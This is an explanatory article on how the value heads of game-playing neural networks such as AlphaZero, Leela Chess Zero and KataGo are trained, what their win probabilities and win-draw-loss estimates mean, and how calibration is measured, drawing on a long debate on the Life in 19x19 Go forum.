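# Win-probability estimates from game-playing neural networks: what a value head predicts and whether it is calibrated

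## What does a value head output, and how is it trained?

A value head is the part of a game-playing neural network that predicts the result of a game from a single position. DeepMind developed the design and used it in AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, and then in AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Open-source programs such as Leela Chess Zero and KataGo use the same design. These programs often show the value head's output to users as a chance of winning. This interpretation has a basis in how the output is produced, but it requires care, especially in games that can end in a draw.

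### Two outputs and a search

The network takes a position as input, including the pieces or stones on the board, whose turn it is, and anything else the rules require, such as castling rights in chess. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) describe the network as a shared stack of layers, the torso, with two heads on top. The policy head gives a probability to each legal move, and the value head gives a single number for the whole position. The original AlphaGo used three networks for this work. AlphaGo Zero merged them into one, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) singles out as a striking simplification.

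The engine uses both heads to choose a move through Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each round of the search, called a simulation, starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, favoring those with a high average value so far, a high policy probability and few earlier visits. When the simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it. The engine then uses that value to update the running average for every move along the path, switching between the players' perspectives at each move because a good position for White is equally bad for Black. After several hundred simulations, most of the visits have gone to one or two moves, and in a match the engine plays the most visited one.

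An engine that searches has two value estimates for the same position. The raw value is the value head's output before any search. The search value is the average of many raw values computed during the search. AutoGo, a Go program with a teaching mode, lets users compare the two because a gap between them shows that looking ahead changed the engine's estimate of a move.

An error in the value head's output can change the result of a game. Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran Leela Chess Zero on endgames with three or four pieces, which computers have solved completely. In one position with king and queen against king and queen, White had a king move that won and another that only drew. The value head gave the drawing move a higher raw value (0.2834) than the winning move (0.2707). With more simulations the order reversed, because the value head was more accurate about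 the positions further down the winning line.

Search also makes the engine a much stronger player. Strength is measured in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a rating of 3,055 for a player that always chose the policy head's most probable move, and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero with search. The player without search would have practically no chance against the full engine. This difference matters for the value head because it is trained on games the full engine plays.

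### The training loop

Silver and colleagues start AlphaGo Zero from a network with random weights, so its first games are close to random play. The same cycle of self-play and training then repeats.

1. The engine plays a game against itself (self-play). It runs a fresh search for every move on both sides, with 1,600 simulations each. For the first 30 moves it draws its move at random in proportion to the visits, and after that it takes the most visited one. A dose of random noise in the policy probabilities adds further variety.
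2. The game ends and the rules give a result: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss.
3. The engine stores each position of the game with two labels. One is the set of visit proportions from the search at that point. The other is the final result, from the side of the player whose turn it was.
4. The training program draws positions at random from recent games and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the policy head's output moves towards the visit proportions and the value head's output towards the result. The adjusted network goes on to play new games.

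In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move and played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's machine-learning chips generating the games. Leela Chess Zero uses the same two training labels. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of one of its networks, describes a policy head trained on visit counts and a value head trained on the final outcome.

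The value label is coarse because each position is labelled with the final result of its game, not scored individually. If White is a queen up on move 30, blunders on move 50 and loses, the position on move 30 is still labelled a loss for White. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, Wu (2020) describes the difficulty as "one noisy binary result per entire game". KataGo's main run drew about 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, or about 57 positions per result.

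Wu had KataGo play more training games by searching less on most turns. It ran a full search of 600 simulations, later 1,000, on a quarter of the turns and a quick search of 100, later 200, on the rest. Positions from the quick searches were left out of the training data. The policy head needs the full searches for its labels, but the value head gains more from a larger number of finished games, even if the play is slightly worse.

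### Why the output tends towards an average

To move an output towards its label, the training program needs a measure of how far off it is. That measure is the loss. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both use

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the value head's output and z the result of the game. Only the squared error (z − v)² concerns the value head. The middle term compares the policy head's probabilities p with the visit proportions π, and the last one keeps the weights θ from growing too large.

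KataGo treats the result as a choice between two categories, win and loss, and gives a probability to each. Its loss for the value head is the cross-entropy

−Σ z(r) log ẑ(r), summed over r = win, loss

where z(r) is 1 for what happened and 0 for what did not, and ẑ(r) is the predicted probability. So the sum comes down to a single term, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual result. (Wu multiplies it by 1.5 to set its weight against the rest of the training.)

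The two formulas look different but pull the output to the same place. Take one position that occurs in n training games, with results z₁ to zₙ, and let m be the average of those results. For any output v, the total squared error splits up as

Σ(zᵢ − v)² = Σ(zᵢ − m)² + n(m − v)²

because the deviations from an average add up to zero and the cross term drops out. The output has no influence on Σ(zᵢ − m)². The remaining part, n(m − v)², is never negative and vanishes only when v = m. The squared error is therefore smallest when the value head outputs the average result.

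For the cross-entropy, suppose the player to move won k of the n games and the network gives a win the probability q. The total loss is

−k log q − (n − k) log(1 − q)

and its slope with respect to q is −k/q + (n − k)/(1 − q). The slope is negative when q is below k/n, zero when q equals k/n and positive above it, so the minimum lies at the share of games won.

Suppose, for example, that a position occurs in ten games and the player to move wins seven. The table gives the average loss per game for three possible forecasts. A win counts as 1 and a defeat as 0, and the logarithms are natural.

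| Forecast of a win | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.250 | 0.765 |

In both columns, the loss is lowest at a forecast of 70%. Squared error is the same for a forecast 20 points too low as for one 20 points too high, while cross-entropy is higher for the overconfident forecast. Even the best forecast has substantial loss, because the games ended differently and one number cannot match every result.

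Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's value output, v, as an estimate of the probability that the player to move wins, but they train it on results of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. To convert v to a probability of winning, use (1 + v)/2. For example, seven wins and three losses average 0.4, which corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. An output of zero means an even game.

The case for reading the output as a probability is that training pushes it towards the share of wins among the training games that pass through the position. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026), Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo on a sabbatical, explains this with the opening. With a single stone on the board, nobody can tell who will win, so the label on any one such position is close to a coin flip. Over hundreds of thousands of games, about half go each way, and the output ends up near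 0.5. It drifts up or down as the game goes on and the results of similar positions become more lopsided. The average is specific to the games used for training, though Jang says the same reasoning holds for any set of games, human or self-play.

The derivation also assumes that the network can adjust its output for each position independently. But one set of weights produces the outputs for all positions, and most Go or chess positions past the opening appear at most once in the training data. In practice, the network averages results over positions it treats as alike. The derivation therefore cannot show that the network is calibrated, meaning that positions rated at 70% are won 70% of the time, especially when the training games are flawed.

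### Draws and the expected score

Go almost always has a winner. Chess often doesn't, and a single number then stops being a winning chance. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave a draw the result 0, halfway between a loss and a win, and left the squared error as it was. They were explicit about the consequence: AlphaGo Zero estimates the probability of winning, AlphaZero the expected outcome. By the same derivation as before, v now tends towards the average of a mix of +1, 0 and −1, which is the share of wins minus the share of losses. Converted with (1 + v)/2, it becomes

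expected score = P(win) + ½ P(draw)

which is also how chess tournaments normally count, with a point for a win and half a point for a draw.

Expected score and the chance of winning can differ widely when strong engines play each other. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a leading conventional chess engine, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, so it scored 64% while winning 28% of the games. With the black pieces it won 3 games and drew 47, scoring 53% while winning 6%. Reading an accurate forecast of that 53% score as the chance of a win would overstate the chance almost ninefold.

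Until July 2019, Leela Chess Zero used a single expected score, with a draw counted as half a point. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, the developers' account, calls the half-point for draws a workaround. Leela also converted its expected score into centipawns, originally hundredths of a pawn, because chess programs traditionally score positions in pawns or centipawns and the protocol that connects engines to display programs still uses that unit. The account criticizes the unit because a player who is one pawn behind can usually hold the position and a player who is two behind mostly can't, whereas going from ten pawns to eleven changes nothing.

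Every Leela network since July 2019 has had a win-draw-loss (WDL) output, which gives a separate probability for each result. Training it requires only adding a third category to the cross-entropy loss. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network whose training includes this loss. As in the two-way case, each output tends towards the share of training games with that result. The network also has a single-number value output, trained by squared error, and another output that predicts the size of that squared error.

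The sample line that LCZero prints reads "wdl 395 324 281", in thousandths, next to a score of 33 centipawns. That means a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss. The expected score is 39.5 + 16.2 = 55.7%. But the same 55.7% fits very different positions, two of which are easy to construct:

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score | Average points at 3-1-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
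| LCZero's sample | 39.5% | 32.4% | 28.1% | 55.7% | 1.51 |
| Quiet position (constructed) | 12.4% | 86.6% | 1.0% | 55.7% | 1.24 |
| Position without draws (constructed) | 55.7% | 0% | 44.3% | 55.7% | 1.67 |

In the quiet position, the player to move wins about one game in eight and almost never loses. In the position without draws, that player wins more than half the games and loses the rest. An expected score of 55.7% is compatible with any winning chance from 11.4% (no losses) to 55.7% (no draws), and the output of a single-number value head doesn't show where in that range a position lies.

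This would matter to a player under a different scoring rule, as the last column of the table shows. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) turns its WDL output into one score by the usual count of 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. It also mentions that some events, including the Bilbao Chess Masters, have used football's three points for a win and one for a draw to discourage quick draws. Under that rule, the three positions are no longer worth the same. Anyone can calculate their new values from the WDL output, but not from an expected score alone.

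A constant score of zero centipawns would describe both a game in which either side could win and one that looks drawn from early on. LCZero compares two such draws from the season 17 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running contest between programs. In game 53, Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela's estimated probability of a draw stayed below one half up to move 50, with solid winning chances for both sides. In game 71, Leela's output pointed to a draw from early on.

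The search has to rank moves on a single scale, so the engine usually converts the three numbers back into one. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a report on building a chess engine with little computing power, describes an engine that works this way. Its search converts the WDL output to an expected value when it needs one, and the draw probability stays available for training and diagnosis. The project switched from a single number to WDL partway through but kept no isolated comparison of playing strength before and after, so it provides no evidence that the switch made the engine stronger. The WDL output does let a person reading it see the chances of a win and a draw separately.

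## Whose chance of winning is it, if perfect play has only one result?

Go and chess have no dice or hidden cards. If both players always made the best move, each position would lead to one fixed result, and a player's chance of winning would be either 0% or 100%. An engine's estimate of 70% could therefore be the chance of winning for particular players who make mistakes, or it could reflect how little the network can determine from the position.

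### One result for every position

The fixed result is the position's game-theoretic value. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), which checks networks against exact solutions, defines this value as +1 if the player to move can force a win, −1 if the opponent can, and 0 for a draw. A program can find it by working backwards from finished games. A position is worth +1 if at least one legal move leaves the opponent in a lost position, −1 if every move leaves the opponent in a won one, and 0 otherwise. By Zermelo's theorem, every position in a finite two-player game with perfect information and no chance has such a value.

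*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the original AlphaGo paper, starts from the same fact, that perfect play from a given position has only one result. Calculating that result takes far too long for most positions. Course notes from the University of Alberta, *review interactive way to go 11-19*, list solutions for Go boards of up to 30 points and describe the search as infeasible from 8×8 upwards, while a full board has 361 points. For chess, Silver and colleagues mention only a common belief that perfect play leads to a draw.

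Most Go engines train under rules that exclude draws. The rules forbid repeating an earlier position, and komi, the points White gets for moving second, includes a half point. So under perfect play, Black's chance of winning from any position is either 0% or 100%, and an estimate of 70% is off by either 70 or 30 percentage points.

Real engines fall short of perfect play even late in the game. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) built a dataset of endgame puzzles with known exact scores and optimal moves, and KataGo scored 90.8% on it. Without such mistakes, a win percentage would have nothing to measure. Bill Spight wrote in *Find the best move (AI will be no help)*, on the Go forum Life in 19x19, that the idea of a winrate as a probability "depends upon AI missing something".

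### Two readings of 70%

Suppose an engine shows 70% for Black. On the replay reading, Black would win about 70 of 100 games that the engine played against itself from this position, because Black has an advantage but both sides will make mistakes that can still change the result. On the ignorance reading, the same side would win nearly all of the 100 games, and 70% is the probability the network assigns to that side being Black.

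A reply to Yakago (2020) in another Life in 19x19 thread, *Has anyone done human/bot winrate correlation 'experiments'?*, illustrates the ignorance reading with a capturing race. Two groups of stones have surrounded each other, and the one that captures first survives. Working out which group will win can take a long, exact calculation. If the network can't do that calculation, its output may stay at 70% even though the same side will almost always win.

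*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the standard names for the two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, as in a coin toss, and more information can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and can be reduced by learning more, for example through a deeper search that might settle the capturing race.

Training on game results can't separate uncertainty in the outcome itself from uncertainty due to the model's inability to tell positions apart. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the example of predicting from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. A model may give 50% to a set of scans because every scan is ambiguous, or because the set is an even mix of clear cases that it can't tell apart. With only one label per scan, the data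 look the same in both cases.

The same holds for Go. Suppose the network can't tell apart a large group of positions, each of which occurs in one training game. They might all be open positions in which Black has a 70% chance of winning, or they might be capturing races, of which Black is certain to win 70% and lose 30%. Either way, the training program receives a list of results in which Black won about 70% of the games, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs about 70%.

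A second, independent game from each position would expose the difference:

| Results of two games from one position | Open positions | Settled races |
|---|---|---|
| Black wins both | 49% | 70% |
| One win each | 42% | 0% |
| White wins both | 9% | 30% |

Let p be Black's true chance of winning from a position in the group, and let m be the average of p over the group. The share of positions in which Black wins both games equals the average of p², which is m² plus the variance of p. With m = 0.7, m² is 0.49. The share is exactly 0.49 for the open positions, so p doesn't vary among them. It is 0.70 for the settled races, and the excess of 0.21 is the largest variance possible for that average.

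*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a training method. The model predicts one result for an input after seeing another result for the same input. If the extra result improves the prediction, the model was missing something about that input. In a settled race, seeing one Black win would raise the forecast of a Black win in the second game from 70% to 100%, but in an open position the forecast would stay at 70%.

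Self-play rarely supplies such pairs, because few positions past the opening occur twice. Adding an output for uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. Leela Chess Zero has one that predicts the squared error of its value, but if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the average squared error at a value of 0.4 is 0.84 for both open positions and settled races. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) finds more generally that there seems to be no loss function that rewards a model for accurately representing its epistemic uncertainty, as ordinary losses reward accurate probabilities.

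On the replay reading, the share of games won depends on how much randomness the replays contain, as well as on the position. In *This 'n' that* (2019), David Wu, who wrote KataGo and posts on the forum as lightvector, pointed out that many engines randomize their self-play moves only early in the game. After that they may always play the move their search ranks highest. If so, every replay from move 150 would be the same game, and Black would win either all 100 or none.

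### The Life in 19x19 debate

Spight had started the argument with *On the accuracy of winrates* in August 2018, when players were using engines to review their games. He argued that an engine's winrates were not the win rates of anything known. A 60% for White, in his view, didn't mean that White would win about 6,000 of 10,000 games under stated conditions. He wanted a margin of error, so that players could judge how confident to be that Black is ahead at 55%, or whether a move rated 1.2 points above another is really better.

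A member called dfan, who worked professionally on neural networks, answered that the number does have a unit, which is the fraction of games the engine would win against itself from that position. He reasoned that training moves the output towards the share of games won. Spight called this a plausible theory that still needed testing. dfan then qualified his claim, saying that an output of 62.4% needn't mean 624 wins in 1,000 games, because the engine changes during training and the network only approximates its targets.

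dfan's claim holds in that form because it follows from the loss function. But values in the right unit can still be inaccurate, just as a speedometer marked in kilometres per hour can read 10% too high. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a project that trains networks to play competitive Pokémon battles, found an error of this kind. On about 36,000 positions from one network's self-play, the network's values averaged 0.12 above the actual results on a scale from −1 to +1, or 6 percentage points. The gap was 0.28 on the first two turns and 0.01 after turn 7. Pokémon involves chance and hidden information, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about Go.

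In November 2019 a member called TelegraphGo went further than Spight and described winrates as mostly an arbitrary number that programmers had confined between 0 and 1. Only the limits are arbitrary, because the training loss depends on the values between them. Squaring every output would keep the moves in the same order, but it would raise the loss if the outputs had matched the share of games won.

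In August 2019 Wu asked Spight what the margin of error was supposed to be relative to. *This 'n' that* has his list of candidates, each with a drawback:

| Compare the estimate with | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Perfect play | An estimate of 60% is off by exactly 40 or 60 points, and nobody can say which |
| The engine against itself, at its training settings | This may also be 0% or 100%, depending on details of the randomization |
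| Professionals against professionals | The errors are often far larger than a few points, because professionals regularly lose games that engines rate as nearly won |
| The engine's own estimate several moves later | The answer depends on how many moves later, and at the end of the game it is 0% or 100% |
| The engine's estimate on the next move | It is easy to measure but mostly reflects short-term fluctuation |

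He also argued that a probability for a yes-or-no event already measures its own uncertainty. If a calibrated engine gives Black an 80% chance, Black wins 80% of the time, and in those games the forecast was 20 points too low. In the other 20%, Black loses and the forecast was 80 points too high. These errors average out to zero (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80), and their spread can be calculated from the 80% alone. He compared this to a weather station that gives a 70% chance of rain, where the 70% describes the station's uncertainty about whether it will rain.

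Wu's argument holds only for a calibrated engine, as he said himself, and Spight's complaint was that nobody had checked the calibration. The argument explains why a single forecast has no margin of error, but it doesn't show that the forecast is accurate. If Black wins only 74% of the positions rated 80%, the forecast has an error of 6 percentage points in the ordinary sense.

moha, in *On the accuracy of winrates*, had made a stronger claim the year before: an engine that knew its margin of error would fold it into the estimate. A 55% with a large potential error should move towards 50%, which leaves a single number and no margin. Spight replied that the adjusted number could equal the original and the error term would still be there. On this point Spight was right. Suppose half the positions rated 60% are really worth 50% and the other half 70%. The average is still 60%, so there is nothing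 to correct, yet each position is off by 10 points. moha's adjustment applies when the estimates are biased, for example when they are systematically too extreme.

For an engine that has to choose a move immediately, moha's conclusion mostly holds, because the expected result is the same either way. The uncertainty matters more if the engine can keep searching. In the thread where Spight and moha debated this, a member called chut suggested that an error term could direct the search towards uncertain moves. In the capturing race, for example, a few more moves of calculation might turn 70% into nearly 0% or 100%.

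A margin of error is easier to define for a score than for a win. Wu exempted scores from his argument because they aren't yes-or-no events. In *What is the result?*, Spight gives the example of a move worth 5 points to whichever player makes it first. While nobody knows which player that will be, the territory estimate has a 5-point margin of error.

Spight also tried to measure an error by comparing two analyses of the same game. Both came from a version of Leela Zero using the network from Facebook's ELF project, with one set to 100,000 search steps per position and the other to 200,000. If the differences between them were random, their sign should have flipped about 68 times over the 137 positions. After he adjusted for the typical difference, it flipped 50 times. The smaller search therefore tended to misjudge several positions in a row in the same direction, presumably because the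 same feature was still on the board. The two analyses differed by 3 points or more in 11 positions. But both searches used the same network, so the comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake they shared. Spight acknowledged that estimates can be precise and still wrong, and he later called his 4% margin for ELF an educated guess.

Even a reliable margin of error for each position wouldn't settle whether one move is better than another. Wu gave the example of two moves that lead to almost the same continuation, except for one small exchange. Any misjudgment of the rest of the board affects both estimates and cancels when the player compares them. If each estimate has a typical error of 2 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the typical error of the difference is about 0.6 points.

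The disagreement about perfect play ended in November 2019. Spight had described the winrate as an estimate of the probability of winning under perfect play, given what we know. Uberdude (2019), in *Find the best move (AI will be no help)*, objected that the margin of error could then only be x% or (100 − x)%, because perfect play has only one result, and Wu agreed. Spight answered that the ninth card in a shuffled deck has a 1/52 probability of being the jack of diamonds, and that this probability isn't a mistake even if the card turns out to be the jack. Wu accepted this as a Bayesian reading, in which a probability measures someone's uncertainty, and suggested wording that made clear whose uncertainty it was.

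That explains what a probability of a perfect-play win could mean, but value heads don't train on perfect-play results. Wu noted in the same exchange that self-play during training is deliberately noisy and weaker than the engine's best play. To turn the output into a belief about perfect play, one also has to judge how closely those games approximate it.

### Which players, and how strong?

A winrate therefore has to be defined for a player population, meaning the players, time limits and starting positions whose games it is meant to describe. In *Was the ear-reddening move a divine move?*, lightvector described the population behind a search value of 65%. The engine follows what look like good moves for both sides and reaches positions that the network rates as similar to training positions won about 65% of the time. In those training games, a slightly older and weaker version of the engine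 played itself, with a fixed amount of search and more randomness than usual. The 65% doesn't directly estimate how often the current engine would win, especially with a much longer search.

The win-probability estimate is even less informative about human players. In *On the accuracy of winrates*, a member called Gomoto reported reaching about 70% in six consecutive tournament games and losing each one to a silly tactical mistake. If 70% had been Gomoto's own chance of winning, six such losses would happen about once in 1,370 tries. Players are more likely to report streaks like this than ordinary results, so the story is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a position can be good for the engine and much less safe for the person playing it. Calvin Clark made the same point about Ke Jie, one of the world's top professionals, writing that a position that is won for Ke Jie "is not necessarily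 won for me". Developers can refit the estimates to human games, but the results then describe the chosen group of players.

Strength matters because stronger players waste less of a lead. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose Black leads by 5 points and the mistakes still to come shift the final score by a random amount that follows a bell curve centered on zero. Black's chance of winning depends on how large the shifts typically are:

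| Typical shift (standard deviation) | Black's chance with a 5-point lead |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 60% |
| 10 points | 69% |
| 5 points | 84% |
| 2 points | 99% |

As the mistakes shrink towards zero, the chance approaches 100%, the result under perfect play.

Wu saw this pattern in the engines of 2018, including Leela Zero, a public reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, and ELF OpenGo (Facebook AI, 2019). Wu found that the stronger networks usually gave more extreme values for the same lead, and that ELF's estimate could jump to 95% after a small opening error. In the discussion between Spight and moha, pnprog, who wrote a program for reviewing Go games, concluded that Leela Zero and ELF don't necessarily contradict each other if they give the same position 55% and 68%. Each figure can be right for games between players of that engine's strength.

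However, a more extreme estimate doesn't prove that an engine is stronger. In the thread with Uberdude, members discussed a newer Leela Zero network that gave White about a 57% chance of winning from an empty board with a komi of 7.5. Uberdude thought this could be a sign of strength, since a stronger player would make better use of a komi that was slightly too high. Another member, jlt, pointed out that AlphaGo gave White only 52.9%, and suspected that Leela Zero's style of play at the time happened to favor White.

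The empty board without komi shows the difference between perfect play and an engine's percentage more clearly. White can't have a forced win, because Black could pass and take over White's role. Spight recalled estimates of a fair komi between 7 and 9 points, which suggests that Black wins comfortably under perfect play. Yet in the thread started by Yakago, Dave Sigaty reported that KataGo gave Black only about 87%. One could reasonably be more confident than that that Black wins under perfect play. The remaining 13% allows for games in which Black loses the lead.

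Sigaty used the figure to warn against comparing percentages from different stages of a game. He wrote that 85% at move 200 probably means a lead of half a point, but that it means something quite different at move 50. In the bell-curve model, a 7-point lead gives 87% if later mistakes typically shift the score by about 6 points, while a half-point lead gives 85% only if they shift it by about half a point.

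## What would make the number a calibrated forecast?

A value of 70% is a calibrated forecast if players go on to win 70% of the positions that receive it. To write this as a formula, convert the value head's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and call it V. Let Y be the result of the game, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Calibration means that

E[Y | V = v] = v

for every value v that the network gives. The left side is the average result among positions with value v. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses this definition for any model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. In chess, where a draw counts as ½, the same formula describes a calibrated expected score.

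The average result depends on which games are counted, so calibration is relative to a player population. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a comparison of chess variants, therefore defines its expected scores for particular time controls, a rule for selecting moves and one AlphaZero model. Calibration also depends on the stage of the game. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had Stockfish play against itself at about 1500 Elo and compared its expected scores with the results. Keren fitted a separate curve for each move number, and the fitted results covered a wider range at move 30 than at move 5 because the outcome is easier to predict later in the game.

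Definitions of calibration for a WDL output vary in strictness. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call a model jointly calibrated if all three probabilities match the results among cases that receive the same three numbers. A looser definition requires each probability to match separately, and a still looser one requires only the expected score to match. An engine could meet the last definition by forecasting 40% wins and 30% draws for games that end with 20% wins and 70% draws, because the expected score is 55% either way.

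### Measuring it

Few positions share exactly the same value, so a test sorts them into bins, such as all positions rated between 70% and 80%. For bin k, let n_k be the number of positions, f_k their average forecast and y_k the share of them that players won. A reliability diagram plots y_k against f_k. A calibrated engine's points lie near the diagonal. If the engine's values are too extreme, the points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

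The expected calibration error uses the same bins, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains, and reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) · |f_k − y_k|

where N is the total number of positions. Suppose 60 positions have an average forecast of 80% and players win 75% of them, while 40 positions have an average forecast of 30% and players win 40%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

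An ECE of zero can hide errors that cancel within a bin. If players win 72% of the positions rated 62% and 68% of an equal number rated 78%, a bin that holds both groups has an average forecast of 70% and a win rate of 70%. Narrower bins would reveal these errors but contain fewer positions, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes as a trade-off between bias and variance. Chance also raises the ECE, and *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the binned estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. For example, in 100 independent positions that each have a true winning chance of 50%, the observed win rate differs from 50% by about 4 points on average.

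Two other measures need no bins. For forecasts f_i and results y_i,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f_i − y_i)²

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y_i ln f_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − f_i)]

The Brier score and log loss test forecasts with the same squared error and cross-entropy used in training. AlphaZero's squared error is four times the Brier score because its scale, from −1 to +1, is twice as wide as the Brier score's 0 to 1. Perez-Lebel and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no event, so published Brier scores aren't always comparable.

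Log loss grows much faster than squared error as a wrong forecast becomes more confident. If a player loses after being given a 90% chance of winning, the squared error is 0.81 and the log loss is 2.30. If the forecast was 99%, the squared error is only a little higher, at 0.98, but the log loss doubles to 4.61.

### Three calibrated forecasters

Suppose four people estimate Black's chance of winning from each of 100 positions, and Black wins 50. Anna says 50% every time. Ben says 80% for 50 positions, of which Black wins 40, and 20% for the other 50, of which Black wins 10. Clara knows each result in advance and says 100% or 0%. All three are calibrated. Dan sorts the positions as Ben does but says 90% and 10%, so he is not calibrated.

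| Forecaster | Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| Ben | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| Clara | 100% or 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 90% or 10% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.545 |

Anna, Ben and Clara differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated their forecasts are. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) defines sharpness as a feature of the forecasts only, whereas calibration also depends on the results. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) says that forecasters usually aim to be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that, for calibrated forecasts, maximizing sharpness is the same as minimizing the loss. Sharpness has no value without calibration, because anyone can forecast 100%.

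The Brier score combines the two properties. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, write it as

E[(F − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)]

where F is the forecast and η the actual share of wins among positions with that forecast. The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, and the second is what remains after correcting it. For Dan, they are 0.01 and 0.16. Dan's total of 0.17 is much better than Anna's 0.25, although Anna is perfectly calibrated and Dan isn't. A low Brier score is therefore no proof of calibration, and a low ECE is no proof of a useful forecast.

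### A calibrated group with miscalibrated parts

For a position that Black went on to win, Anna may have said 50%, Ben 80% and Clara 100%. At most one of these numbers can be the true probability for that position, yet all three forecasters are calibrated, because calibration is a property of groups of positions and does not determine the probability of any single one.

The definition groups positions by their forecast. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) treats this as one choice of reference class among many. Someone could instead group Go positions by the opening, the stage of the game or the presence of a capturing race, and the forecasts might not be calibrated within those groups. The settled capturing races that a network rates at 70% are an extreme case, because 70% is right for the group as a whole but wrong for each position, which is already won or lost.

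Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this kind of error the grouping loss. It is the variation in true probabilities among cases with the same forecast, and it adds a third part to the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The irreducible loss is what would remain if the forecaster knew every true probability. Anna's calibration loss is zero, so her Brier score of 0.25 is the sum of her grouping loss and the irreducible loss. If Ben's numbers are the true probabilities, Anna's grouping loss is 0.3² = 0.09 and the irreducible loss is 0.16. If the positions are settled and Clara's numbers are the true probabilities, Anna's grouping loss is 0.25 and the irreducible loss is zero. Anna's forecasts, Brier score and reliability diagram are the same in both cases.

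An analyst can detect some of the grouping loss by splitting the positions further. Suppose an engine gives Black a 70% chance of winning in many positions, and Black wins 60% of those with a capturing race and 80% of an equal number without one. The win rates differ from 70% by 10 points each way, so the grouping loss among these positions is at least 0.1² = 0.01. It may be larger, because each half can contain further differences. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used splits of this kind to find grouping loss in trained image and language models, notably on data unlike the training data. Johnson and colleagues mention that one can show with this method that the grouping loss is at least a certain size, but it is hard to show that it is no larger.

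### Consistency from move to move

An engine forecasts the same result again after every move. In a correct sequence of forecasts, nobody can predict from the earlier numbers whether the next one will be higher or lower. If an engine shows 70% for Black and the number is known to average 75% after the next move, it should show 75% already. With p_t for the forecast after move t, always from Black's side, the condition is

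E[p_(t+1) | p_1, …, p_t] = p_t

and a sequence that satisfies it is called a martingale. The forecast can still move a lot. From 70% it might go to 80% two times in three and to 50% one time in three, which averages 70%.

The condition also determines how much the forecast should move in total. Foster and Stine (2021) show in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* that if the forecast starts at p and ends at the result, its squared changes add up to p(1 − p) on average. Anna, Ben and Clara can illustrate this if they now stand for one engine at the start, middle and end of a game. The forecast first moves from 50% to either 80% or 20%, a squared change of 0.3² = 0.09. From 80%, it then rises 20 points four times in five and falls 80 points one time in five, so the average squared change is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. By symmetry, the average is the same from 20%. The total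 is 0.25, which equals 0.5 × 0.5. The two contributions are also the amounts by which the Brier score falls, first from 0.25 to 0.16 and then to 0.

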